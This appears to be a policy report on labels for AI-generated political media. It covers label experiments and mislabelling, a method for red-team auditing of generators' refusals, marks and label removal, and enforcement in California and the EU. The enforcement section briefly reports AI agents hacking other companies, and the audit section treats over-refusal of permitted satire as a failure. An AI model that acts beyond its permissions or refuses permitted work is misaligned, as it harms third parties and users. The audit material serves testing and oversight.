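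The law behind a label may also affect how voters read it. Michigan requires labels only on deceptive media, so a campaign that adds one comes close to admitting deception. A campaign that labels an advertisement in Florida admits only to using a tool, because the state requires labels on all uses of generative AI in political advertisements. Participants in the NYU study liked Michigan's approach least, although most states with such laws had adopted it. They preferred either labels on every use of AI or a ban on deceptive uses.

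### Size, timing and sound

In the AAPC Foundation's study, many viewers missed the disclaimer when it was in small type, while larger type measurably lowered their trust. Strict size rules like Colorado's and New York's therefore help voters see the notice but also give advertisers more reason to leave it out. A campaign that wants to comply while losing the least trust will choose the smallest type the law allows.

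Designers of video labels also have to decide when the notice appears, as First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* notes. Clark and Lewandowsky always showed their warnings before the video, as did Spearing and colleagues, so their results can't show whether a warning at the end would work as well. In the AAPC study, approval dropped as soon as the disclaimer appeared, and viewers paid closer attention from then on. This suggests a notice shown only in the last seconds would come too late to make people examine what they had just seen. California's rule that the written notice must stay on screen throughout the video avoids this problem, at least for viewers who look at it.

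Much less is known about audio. Wittenberg and colleagues tested only still images and list audio among the open questions. The AAPC's advertisement had a synthetic voice, but viewers could also see the candidate and read the disclaimer. Several states require a spoken notice in radio advertisements or phone calls, but none of these experiments tested one. A spoken notice is harder to overlook than small print, but someone who tunes in late will miss one given only at the start. California's requirement to repeat the notice every two minutes is a reasonable precaution, though it doesn't seem to be based on any experiment.

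A speaker's accent can also affect whether people believe a deepfake. Spearing and colleagues made two versions of their first deepfake with the same actress and script, one in a British accent and one in an Indian accent. British participants found the Indian-accented witness more reliable and less likely to be fake, possibly because they were better at hearing flaws in the accent they knew. The difference was much smaller than the effect of the warning, but it suggests that listeners may miss a fake more often when the accent is unfamiliar.

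### Applying the results to real campaigns

Most of the participants came from online panels, where people sign up to answer surveys. Researchers usually remove those who aren't paying attention. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, 4,166 people agreed to take part, and the researchers dropped about 770 who failed two simple attention checks. A television advertisement reaches inattentive people too, so a smaller share of its viewers will read the label.

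Participants also saw each label only once or a few times and answered questions within minutes. A voter may see the hospital clip twenty times in October. Repetition gives her more chances to notice the label, but she may also learn to ignore it. By election day she may remember the speech but forget the label, and none of these experiments followed people long enough to test whether this happens.

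Public familiarity with AI has changed a great deal since Wittenberg and colleagues collected their data in late 2023. In October, 43 percent of voters said that AI advertisements had fooled them during this campaign (Rafferty 2026, *Scripps News poll*). People who already doubt what they see may learn less from a label than participants did in 2023. Labels could also hurt advertisers less, because viewers who knew more about technology were less likely to lose trust in the AAPC's advertisement when they saw its disclaimer.

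Labels may matter more as deepfakes improve. In Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment, 30 of the 50 people who saw a deepfake with a warning believed it was fake. Only 6 of those 30 mentioned the warning as a reason, while 24 mentioned something about the video itself, such as a visual flaw. The researchers made that video in 2024 or earlier. A clip from a current model gives viewers fewer flaws to find, so they have to rely more on the label.

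## What labels do to unlabelled media, and the cost of labelling too much

Labelling some media as AI-generated can make people trust unlabelled media more, including fakes such as the hospital clip once the consultant has cropped out its label. Labels can also make people doubt a true claim or a real photograph that carries one. The first effect is a reason to label as much AI media as possible, while the second is a reason to label less.

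### Why a missing label can reassure people

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *The implied truth effect*, which tested fact-checkers' warnings on some false news headlines. People believed the headlines with warnings less, but they believed the rest more than a control group that saw no warnings. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), convert both effects to a scale from 0 to 1. Warnings lowered belief in the headlines that carried them by about 0.032 and raised belief in the others by about 0.011. Larger warnings in a second experiment strengthened both effects, but the rise was still roughly a third of the fall. The usual explanation is that readers assumed fact-checkers had approved the headlines without warnings.

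AI labels could have a similar effect, which First Draft called an "implied un-manipulated effect". Trusting an unlabelled picture a little more is partly reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 political pictures in a feed are AI-generated and 10 of those are labelled. Then 10 of the 90 unlabelled pictures are AI-generated, so the chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-generated is about 11%, down from 20% without labels.

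Viewers who overestimate how many AI pictures carry labels will trust unlabelled pictures too much. Someone who thinks labels cover 90% of AI pictures would put the chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-made at about 2%. Even an accurate estimate can mislead viewers about the hospital clip, because people who intend to deceive are the most likely to remove the label. A realistic clip of a candidate saying something damaging is therefore more suspect than the average unlabelled picture.

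The comparison with fact-checking is also imperfect. Readers may assume that a headline without a warning has passed a fact-check, but a picture without an AI label should suggest only that a camera took it, and even a real photograph can have a false caption.

### Experiments on unlabelled images

In April 2025 Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users twelve Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six used real press photographs. The other six used fake pictures, almost all generated or altered with AI, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A control group saw no labels. In two other groups, three of the six fake pictures, chosen at random for each person, carried a label, which read "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other. Participants rated whether each event had really happened, from 0 (definitely not) to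 1 (definitely).

Each label lowered a picture's rating by about 0.09. Seeing labels raised participants' ratings of unlabelled pictures by 0.019, about a fifth as much, with an uncertainty range of 0.006 to 0.031.

The rise was clear for real photographs, at 0.024, but the rise of 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures was not statistically significant. Part of this apparent side effect is therefore a gain in accuracy. Participants had room to improve, because they rated the six real photographs only about 0.63 on average, and a genuine picture of Donald Trump in a safety vest got 0.53. However, the difference between 0.024 and 0.011 could be due to chance, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say that their experiment was too small to settle the matter. Their participants were also young, with only four aged 65 or older, and unusually skilled at using the internet.

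*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint on two survey experiments with 11,044 respondents in total, supports the German result. Respondents judged political news posts, and those who saw labels on only some of the AI-generated media found the unlabelled content more authentic.

Other researchers found little or no effect. *It Works When It Works* reports an overall effect close to zero on unlabelled AI images, but attributes this to two reactions that nearly cancelled out. Seeing labelled images suggested to people that later, unlabelled ones were more authentic, but also made them more sceptical. If this explanation is right, the balance could change with circumstances. For example, a voter who has just read about a deepfake scandal might react mainly with suspicion.

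Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that labels had no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either of two experiments, which had nearly 5,000 American and British participants in total. The second experiment found a rise of 0.04 on a six-point scale, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.11. The German rise of 0.019 would be roughly 0.095 on that scale, which is within that margin, so the two results are compatible.

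*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI labels make people more likely to believe misleading posts made without AI. In the study, 1,354 people in the United States and the EU judged news posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. People who saw labels were better at rejecting false claims with AI images, but worse at rejecting false claims with human-made images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 on a standard measure where 0 means guessing, compared with 0.47 for people who saw no labels. This difference was only just statistically significant.

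Participants seem to have taken the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although it described only the image. For example, an attack ad might use a real photograph of an empty ward in another county to claim that the opponent closed the local hospital. The photograph needs no AI label, so voters who are used to seeing labels on fakes may be more inclined to believe the ad.

### How many AI images need a label

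The German results allow a rough estimate of how many AI images need labels before labelling reduces belief in AI images on average. Let *c* be the share of AI images that carry a label. Labelled images lose 0.091 and unlabelled images gain 0.019, so the average change is:

−0.091*c* + 0.019(1 − *c*)

This equals zero when *c* is 0.019 / (0.091 + 0.019), or about 17%. If a smaller share of AI images carries labels, people on average believe AI images more than they would with no labels, and if a larger share does, they believe them less. With the lower figure of 0.011, for AI images alone, the break-even point is about 11%. In the experiment, half of the AI images carried labels, so the formula gives an average fall in belief of 0.036.

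These thresholds are very uncertain. The margin of error around 0.019 gives break-even points from 6% to 25%. The fact-checking warnings that Pennycook and colleagues tested would break even at about 26%, because the rise was larger relative to the fall. The figure of 0.091 is also slightly too high for this purpose. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared labelled images with all unlabelled ones, and about half of the ratings of unlabelled images came from the groups that saw labels, who probably trusted those images a little more. Correcting for this moves the break-even point from 17% to about 19%.

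The more serious problem is that the formula treats all AI images as equally harmful, which makes labelling look better than it is. A campaign that fabricates a speech has a much stronger reason to remove the label than one that illustrates its nursing plan with an AI-generated waiting room. The AI images that gain credibility from being unlabelled will therefore tend to be the more deceptive ones. The table shows how the break-even point changes if the same change in belief matters more for an unlabelled image than for a labelled one.

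| How much more belief in an unlabelled image matters | Break-even share, if unlabelled images gain 0.019 | Break-even share, if they gain 0.011 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 17% | 11% |
| 5 times as much | 51% | 38% |
| 10 times as much | 68% | 55% |

About three in ten of the AI advertisements that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by September 2026 carried an AI disclaimer. That share is higher than both figures in the top row and lower than all the others, so whether labelling at that level helps depends on how much more deceptive the unlabelled advertisements are, which nobody has measured.

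The formula also assumes that unlabelled images gain 0.019 whatever share of AI images is labelled. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured the gain only when half of AI images were labelled. People who rarely see labels may not notice when one is missing. If the gain grew in proportion to the share labelled, labelling would reduce average belief in AI images at any level of coverage, and there would be no break-even point. But at 90% coverage, each fake that escaped labelling would gain about 0.034 instead of 0.019.

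Finally, the formula counts every fall in belief as a benefit. This makes sense for the picture of Tyson, because the event never happened, but some AI-generated images illustrate true claims.

### Doubt about accurate media

Altay and Gilardi measured how an AI label affects true claims. In their first experiment, nearly 2,000 Americans saw true headlines from news organisations and false ones debunked by fact-checkers. Each story had one headline written by a human and another by ChatGPT. A label attributing the article to AI lowered ratings by an average of 2.66 percentage points. The effect was similar whether the headline was true or false, and whether a human or ChatGPT had written it. Labelling false headlines as false lowered their ratings by 9.33 points.

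The AI label reduced belief in true and false headlines about equally, so it did not help people tell them apart. If wrongly doubting a true item does as much harm as believing a false one, such a label is useful only when most of the items that carry it are false. Most realistic videos of politicians making shocking statements may be false, but most of what campaigns make with AI, including translated leaflets and pictures of waiting rooms, probably isn't.

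Experiments with images had similar results. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people were less likely to believe true claims when they appeared with a labelled AI image. The researchers wrote the captions for these posts because they couldn't find enough true posts with AI images on fact-checking sites, so the posts may have seemed less natural than the others. Respondents in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* were also less willing to share true posts that carried labels.

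The doubt does not seem to spread far beyond the labelled item. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a representative sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, styled like a BBC News page. A closing statement that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. The statement also made readers less interested in the policy, but it didn't significantly change their support for it or their general concern about misinformation. A campaign that labels its waiting-room picture may therefore make that advertisement somewhat less credible without making voters more cynical about news in general.

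In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang asked 433 people in China to rate short health posts written by GPT-4. A red AI label made accurate posts less credible, as in the other experiments, but made false ones more credible. Lin and Zhang had selected false posts that earlier readers found fairly unconvincing, and they note that Chinese audiences view AI more favourably than Western ones do. Some participants may have taken AI authorship as a sign of competence. The result suggests that a label does not always make people more careful, though it may not apply to a realistic video of a local candidate, which is very different from a written health tip.

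### Labels on media that AI did not make

An incorrect label has no benefit to offset its drawbacks. A campaign could end up with one if a cautious lawyer adds the disclaimer to every advertisement, or if a tool treats a brightened photograph as AI-generated.

The political consultants' study tested this case. Its disclaimer made viewers more distrustful even of the mock advertisement that used no AI, so flaws in AI-generated footage can't explain that result.

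The label's wording may explain part of the result. According to Campaigns & Elections, the researchers chose "manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" as the most generic disclosure that state laws require, but "manipulated" still suggests wrongdoing. The foundation of the consultants' trade group sponsored the study, and the group's director of advocacy, Julie Sweet, used the findings to criticise current disclosure rules. An independent test of wrongly labelled advertisements would be more convincing.

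Many people already suspect that real photographs are AI-generated. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article about protests in California, with either a press photograph or a closely matched AI image. Participants could not tell the two apart. Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2% said that AI had made it, compared with 45.8% of those who saw the AI image without a label.

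People who thought the image was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to sign up for the outlet's newsletter, even if they had seen the real photograph. Adena and colleagues could not assign these beliefs at random, so people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect AI. The labels made almost no difference to sign-ups, which ranged from 36.5% to 39.3% across the four groups.

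This level of suspicion makes wrong labels more damaging in politics. If a newspaper publishes a real photograph of a candidate meeting a donor, nearly half of its readers might doubt it even without a label. If a platform then added an AI label by mistake, those readers would have a reason to dismiss the photograph, and the candidate could cite the label as evidence against it.

### Meta's change of label

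People seem to assume that an AI label means AI did everything. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi gave some participants one of three definitions of "AI-generated". In the first, a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its clarity and style. In the second, AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. In the third, AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label had no significant effect on participants who read either of the first two definitions. It had about the same effect on those who got no definition as on those who read the third.

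Meta had a similar problem with images. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, it hurriedly changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after a backlash from users who thought it had wrongly flagged their images. The new label links to further details and makes a weaker claim about AI's role in a photographer's image, but a voter who sees it on the hospital clip also learns less than she would have from the old wording. The change may not help the photographer much, because Altay and Gilardi expect people to read vague labels, including "AI info", as meaning that AI made the content with no human supervision.

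A specific label might avoid both problems. "AI removed an object from this photograph" is fairer to the photographer than "Made with AI", and "AI generated this video and voice" gives a voter more information than "AI Info". The provider of a generator is in a better position than Meta to write such a label, and could reuse the created-or-altered record that SB 1000 already requires in the hidden mark. How well this would work is still uncertain. Altay and Gilardi tested definitions on text, and had participants repeat the definition before seeing any headlines. Someone scrolling past an advertisement would give the wording much less attention.

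Frequent mistakes could also make people stop trusting labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 people, one of whom said of mislabelling, "if it even happens once then no trust". Most people in the larger survey also expected users to lose trust if they noticed such errors. These are predictions, and people may be less strict in practice.

Accurate labels don't stop people from suspecting errors. One group in the survey saw only correct labels, yet 67.3% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, and 48.9% thought some human-made images were wrongly labelled as AI. The questions may have led people to these answers by mentioning errors. Even so, a provider should expect some complaints about labelling errors even if all its labels are correct.

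### Whether people get used to labels

No experiment seems to have tested whether people learn to ignore AI labels after seeing them repeatedly over weeks or months. The indirect evidence is mixed.

Wang and colleagues had half of their participants first read a paragraph about generative AI and its use in news articles. They expected the label to affect these people more, but its effect on perceived accuracy was weaker. They ran the experiment in mid-2024, when about half of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The weaker effect suggests that labels will cause less doubt as the technology becomes familiar, although reading a paragraph about it is different from using it for years.

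However, Pawelczyk and colleagues found a larger effect for the "AI-generated" label in April 2025 (a fall of 0.27 standard deviations) than American researchers had found for the same words in late 2023 (0.14). The margins of error overlap, and the experiments differed in country and choice of pictures, so this is not good evidence that labels are becoming more powerful. But it does give some reason to doubt that their effect had faded by April 2025.

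Altay and Gilardi argue that the effect of labels will depend on what people come to associate with AI. Labels may cause more doubt if people mostly see AI used to deceive, and less if they mostly see ordinary uses. A rule that puts labels on everything would make less doubt more likely, because voters would see "AI-generated" on hundreds of harmless illustrations and might then give it little thought when it appeared on the hospital clip. People who stopped noticing labels would presumably also stop drawing conclusions from missing ones, so the extra trust in unlabelled media should fade as well.

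### Labelling everything, only deceptive media, or nothing

A provider that labels everything it generates reduces the number of unlabelled fakes. Leaving its files unlabelled wouldn't avoid misplaced trust in unlabelled media, because other companies' labels are already in circulation. In the German results, an unlabelled fake would gain 0.019 from those labels, while a labelled one would lose 0.091. That favours labelling, whatever share of AI images other companies label.

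Labelling too much harms users whose AI images mislead nobody, such as the campaign with the waiting-room picture. Precisely worded labels could reduce that harm. No single provider can ensure that everything voters see is labelled, because it can't label files from altered open-weight models or stop users from cropping labels out. A high proportion of the pictures that remain unlabelled will probably be deliberate fakes.

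Labelling only deceptive media would leave the waiting-room picture unlabelled and keep labels rare enough for people to notice. But the provider would have to recognise deception, and its mistakes could do more harm than under a general rule. If viewers believe that the provider labels whatever is misleading, they may assume that it checked an unlabelled clip and found nothing wrong. The rise in belief in unlabelled items was about a third of the direct effect for Pennycook and colleagues' fact-checking warnings, but only a fifth for the labels in the German experiment. This is consistent with the absence of a label reassuring people more when the labels are about truth, but the experiments used very different materials. Pawelczyk and colleagues give only a combined figure for "AI-generated" and "Misleading", so we can't tell from their results which label has the larger side effect.

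Fact-checkers can apply stronger labels later with fewer of these difficulties, because they can investigate the finished advertisement. Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false AI content as false, because that lowered belief much more than labelling it as AI-generated. A provider could therefore add a neutral label to realistic media when it generates the file and leave others to judge whether the content is true, although that judgement might come too late for a last-minute clip.

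If no provider added visible labels, accurate AI media would avoid the penalty that labels bring, and viewers could not infer anything from a missing label. But fakes would keep their full effect on people who had no other warning. No single provider can bring this about, because election laws require many publishers to add labels and platforms add their own.

Leaving labels off would not restore trust in real photographs either, as nearly half of Adena and colleagues' participants thought a real photograph was AI-generated even when they saw no AI label. Labelling authentic media might do more. When Pennycook and colleagues added "Verified" labels to some headlines, the extra belief in unlabelled headlines disappeared. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" on videos whose metadata supports the claim. A company that makes only a generator can't do this, because it has no record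 of pictures it didn't make, so camera makers, news organisations and platforms would have to. The benefit may be modest. In Adena and colleagues' experiment, adding the photographer's credit to the real picture reduced the share of people who thought AI had made it only from 47.2% to 42.9%.

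## Testing how a provider handles such requests

A provider's model may not follow the provider's policy when a consultant asks for a clip that legally requires disclosure. In 2024, researchers got misleading election images from Midjourney in 65% of their runs, even though its guidelines already banned election images. Testers can check a model's behavior by sending it such requests and recording the outputs, but they first have to decide what counts as a failure.

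### What to measure

A provider can do well on one measure and badly on another. A generator that refuses every request about politics never delivers an unlabelled political deepfake, but it also refuses requests for political satire. Another generator may mark every file it produces yet refuse no requests.

| Measure | What the tester counts | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of covered requests | Requests for media that a named law would require to carry a disclosure | Share the generator declines |
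| Over-refusal | Requests that both the law and the provider's policy allow | Share the generator declines |
| Visible label | Delivered files | Share with a label that people can read at normal size and speed |
| Hidden mark | Delivered files | Share in which a detector finds the mark |
| Legal notice | Reminders and label templates the user receives | Share that are correct for the state, sponsor and date |

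The tester should report each rate separately and compare it with the provider's own rules and with the law. Adding the rates into one score would hide whether a provider enforces its own rules. If Midjourney delivers a campaign image, it has failed to enforce its own ban, whereas Adobe's rules allow the same image.

"Refusal" also needs a precise definition. Greene and colleagues recorded blocked prompts and rewritten prompts separately. OpenAI rewrote prompts to remove politicians' names and Stability AI did not, so counting only blocks would have made the two companies look much alike. A tester today would need separate categories for refusals, changed subjects, cartoons, realistic pictures with a label, realistic pictures without one, and technical errors.

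It is easy to check that a visible label is present but harder to check that people can read it. California's 4 percent rule requires letters about 43 pixels tall on a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel video. Viewers can still miss a label that meets this rule, so the tester should also show the video once, on a phone, to people who don't know the study's purpose, and then ask them what the video said about AI.

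A generator can also make an error by telling a user that the law requires a disclosure when it does not. For example, it would have been wrong to tell the NRSC in March that Texas required a disclosure on the Talarico advertisement.

### Building the prompt set

No benchmark published in 2025 or 2026 seems to test requests for political media that legally requires disclosure. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a safety benchmark for image generators, has political categories that include caricatures of political leaders and official portraits of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. A generator could do well on those categories by refusing parody that most disclosure laws exempt. *OVERT* (2025) tests whether generators refuse harmless requests. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 unsafe ones, in nine categories. That combination is worth copying, although the categories cover safety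 rather than disclosure law.

A tester therefore has to write new prompts and can start from the statutes. For AB 502, the first prompt might ask for a realistic video of an opposing candidate giving an invented speech. Each later version changes one legally relevant fact, for example by asking for an obvious cartoon instead, or only for a brighter copy of a real recording.

The tester can base the remaining requests on real media, for example by describing the Talarico and Blakeman advertisements and asking for something similar. The Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) uses to test detection software, collects real political deepfakes shared on social media since 2018. The campaign posts that Gueorguieva and colleagues gathered would add the more ordinary pictures that campaigns make.

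Greene and colleagues had a language model turn headlines from 31 news sites into photograph requests, a method that produces many prompts with little effort. However, their model also added details of mood and setting, which could change whether a law applies. Two election lawyers should therefore classify each finished prompt independently, on stated assumptions about the state, the sponsor and the release date. The tester should report results separately for prompts on which the lawyers disagree, because neither refusing nor fulfilling those requests is clearly a mistake.

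### Matched prompts and controls

To find out whether a generator treats the parties differently, a tester needs pairs of prompts that are identical except for the politician. Prompts copied from real advertisements would give misleading results. Most of the AI advertisements found by September came from the Republican side, so the prompts would largely be attacks on Democrats.

When Greene and colleagues ran short of headlines, they produced some near-matches, for example by putting Tim Walz's name into a headline about a Kamala Harris rally in Wisconsin. But the two people in a pair should also be about equally prominent. In the weeks around the 2024 election, Stability AI blocked prompts about people on the presidential tickets about three times as often as those about other politicians. A tester who paired a Republican nominee with a Democratic governor could have mistaken that difference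 for party bias.

Other pairs of requests can vary the state or the date. If a user says the hospital clip will run in Colorado, a provider that gives legal notices should give different notices for March and October, but a provider that refuses to fabricate speeches should refuse both requests.

The controls should include parody, a reporter's request for an illustration of how deepfakes work, and a nonpolitical image, such as a crowded waiting room for a furniture company's brochure. If the generator also refuses the brochure image, something other than campaigning is triggering that refusal.

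### Running the requests

The tester should send every prompt through both the consumer app and the developer interface, which other companies' software uses to reach the model. Greene and colleagues tested only developer interfaces, and they warn that testing a model alone can give very different results from testing the complete system around it. An app may have its own filter or add a visible mark. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) treats both the interface and the language as variables in auditing how chatbots moderate election content. The tester should also record the model version, because two versions of ChatGPT responded differently when the Brennan Center asked them to remove a mark.

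Each prompt needs several runs, perhaps five, in random order and in new sessions, so that one refusal doesn't influence the next answer. In a separate session, the tester can ask the generator to remove any label it added.

Software should read the metadata of each original file before anyone converts or crops it. Two people then code the pictures without knowing which provider made them or what the researchers hope to find, and a third settles disagreements. The coders will recognise famous politicians, so the blinding can't be complete.

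Testers should repeat the whole test after each model update and run a smaller set of prompts every week. A test of Stability AI in mid-October 2024 would have found that it blocked almost nothing, and that result would have been out of date by the end of the month. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks chatbots' moderation over time. Fixed prompts become dated as the news changes, so Greene and colleagues suggest replacing old headlines on a schedule. Keeping some prompts unchanged would still allow testers to compare results from different dates.

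### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a tester generates 300 files and finds the hidden mark in all of them. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the generator omits the mark from a share *p* of its files, the chance that 300 randomly chosen files all carry it is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0099, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of files gives approximately the same limit.

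With a 1% limit, a service that makes a million files a day could still be releasing up to 10,000 without a mark. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 files with no failures. The result also applies only to the kinds of file in the sample. If the 300 files are 100 images, 100 videos and 100 audio clips, the limit for each kind is about 3%.

A small test can establish little. Grok agreed to depict all fifteen public figures in the test CJR reported. Even if those fifteen had been a random sample, Grok could, by the same arithmetic, have been refusing as many as 18% of such requests.

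Comparing two groups takes many more prompts. Suppose a generator refuses 50% of requests about one party's candidates and 60% of those about the other's. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. With separate prompts for each party, the number needed per party is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.842 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 388

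1.96 and 0.842 come from the 5% and 80% requirements, and 0.55 is the average refusal rate. The tester therefore needs about 390 prompts per party, or 780 in all. Detecting a gap half as large, between 50% and 55%, takes roughly 1,570 prompts per party. Most published tests are small by this standard. The Center for Countering Digital Hate ran 40 prompts on each tool, so the difference between the failure rates of ChatGPT Plus (28%) and DreamStudio (35%) could easily be due to chance.

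Matched pairs can considerably reduce the number needed. If the generator gives both versions of a prompt the same answer in 80% of pairs, refuses only the second party's version in 15% and refuses only the first party's in 5%, about 155 pairs are enough to detect the same ten-point gap. Pairing doesn't reduce the number if the generator's answers to the two versions are unrelated. That might have been nearly true of OpenAI's service in 2024, which often blocked one wording of a prompt and accepted another.

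Repeated runs can't replace different prompts. Sending 39 prompts ten times each produces 390 answers, but answers to the same prompt are usually correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, the 390 answers carry about as much information as 71 independent ones.

### Who can run the test

The provider is in the best position to run these tests because it can see which filter blocked a prompt and can test a new model before release. In the EU, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires signatories to do some of this testing. They must test their marks and detectors before putting a system on the market and regularly afterwards. The tests measure error rates on their own output and on other material, and check whether marks survive ordinary changes such as compression and cropping. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories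 may use internal ones, and bringing in independent experts is optional.

Outside researchers can test marks without the provider's help. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38% and adequate deepfake labelling in 8%. It would be useful to repeat the study now that the European and Californian duties apply and researchers have better tools. Signatories to the European code must give researchers, journalists and civil society groups free use of their detectors, with no limit on the number of requests. They must also supply results on request as a digitally signed file, which a researcher could show to a regulator. In California, according to Morrison Foerster, providers' free verification tools must accept uploads and links and let users run checks without visiting the provider's website,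 though providers may restrict access to prevent malicious use.

Public authorities can compel providers to answer questions, but mainly about hidden marks. Neither Article 50(2) nor California's act requires a generator to refuse anything. California no longer requires providers to offer a visible label, and the European code only encourages them to. A regulator enforcing these laws therefore has little reason to ask how often a model refuses parody or whether its reminders about the law are correct. The public depends on outside researchers and on what providers choose to publish for that information.

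### Penalties and powers in California and the EU

As it stood when it took effect in August, California's AI Transparency Act set a penalty of $5,000 a day, so one violation lasting 30 days would cost $150,000. The text doesn't make clear whether 300 unmarked files made on one day are 300 violations or one. The attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue, and recovers legal costs after winning. They can also seek court orders, but private individuals cannot sue, as Morgan Lewis points out. A candidate who finds that a provider left the mark off the hospital clip would have to persuade one of these officials to act. SB 1000 added a $50,000 penalty for falsely claiming the exemption for assistive technology.

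European fines are much larger. Breaches of Article 50 can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

The Commission's AI Office and national authorities divide enforcement between them. According to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office supervises AI built into very large platforms and search engines, as well as systems developed within the same corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office therefore probably supervises ChatGPT and Gemini, while a national authority probably supervises a design app that licenses another company's model. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had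 notified the Commission of a single contact point for AI enforcement.

If a national authority gives reasons, it can require a signatory to provide its description of how it complies with the code and access to its marking and detection systems. The description only has to be "high-level", so it may not include how often marks fail.

The AI Office can go further under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act. It can send a simple request for information, which a company may decline but may not answer misleadingly, or issue a formal decision, which the company must obey. It can order the company to give access to an AI system, explain how it works and preserve data. Inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The AI Office can also appoint outside auditors, so it could commission a test like the one described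 here. If a company resists, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

Researchers can start this process, since anyone may file a complaint about a system that the AI Office supervises. A national authority may also refer such a case, and the AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act. The case may end with a fine or with promises from the company that the AI Office makes legally binding. Either way, the AI Office must publish the decision and name the company.

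### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no authority seems to have announced a case against a provider over missing marks under Article 50 or California's act. Both duties are new. Providers of systems already on the European market had until 2 December to comply, so regulators have had only days to act against most of them.

In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) writes that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also reported in October on this first enforcement under the AI Act, which concerns a different problem from the disclosure of political media. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents.

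California's attorney general has also concentrated on such incidents. In September, the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for information from OpenAI. In November the state sued, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Both actions show that the office is willing to use its powers against a large provider, though neither is about labels.

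### Obstacles for outside testers

An audit consists largely of asking for things that providers prohibit. A researcher who requests hundreds of fake speeches looks like a propagandist to an automated system, and the provider may close the account before the audit is finished. Associated Press journalists got an "abuse alert" from Midjourney after two attempts. The European code lets researchers remove metadata for legitimate research despite its general ban on tampering, but this exception doesn't protect researchers who break a provider's rules on what users may generate. Providers could solve the problem by registering research accounts, but those accounts would need to go through the same filters as everyone else's so that researchers test the service political consultants use.

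Other researchers need the prompts to check the work, but once the prompts are published, a provider could adjust its filters to refuse those exact prompts and still answer similar ones. The tester can publish a random half of the set and keep the rest secret. If refusals later rise from 50% to 90% on the published half and stay at 50% on the secret half, the provider has probably tuned its filter to the test. The tester needs to replace the secret half from time to time, because the provider can read every prompt it receives.

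Testers can conclude less from a refusal when the provider keeps its filters secret. They can use matched prompts to show that changing a name changes the answer, but not whether a list of names, a classifier or the model itself caused the change. The AI Office could order the provider to explain, but only as part of enforcing the AI Act.

Providers also control the tools that detect their watermarks. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), which is mainly about text, notes that Article 50 requires neither a common test method nor an independent audit, and allows detection to run entirely through interfaces that vendors control. If a test includes only marked files, a detector that labels everything as marked will get a perfect score. A tester can guard against this by adding 300 images, a mix of real photographs and pictures from generators that don't use the same mark, with file names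 that don't reveal their source. If the detector flags none of them, its false-alarm rate on such images is probably below 1%.

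## Tracing labels and marks after publication

A tester can check a file for marks as soon as the generator makes it, but voters and journalists see a copy that may since have passed through an editing program, an advertising system and a social network. Whether they can still tell where it came from depends on the kind of mark and what each system did to the file.

### How Content Credentials and SynthID work

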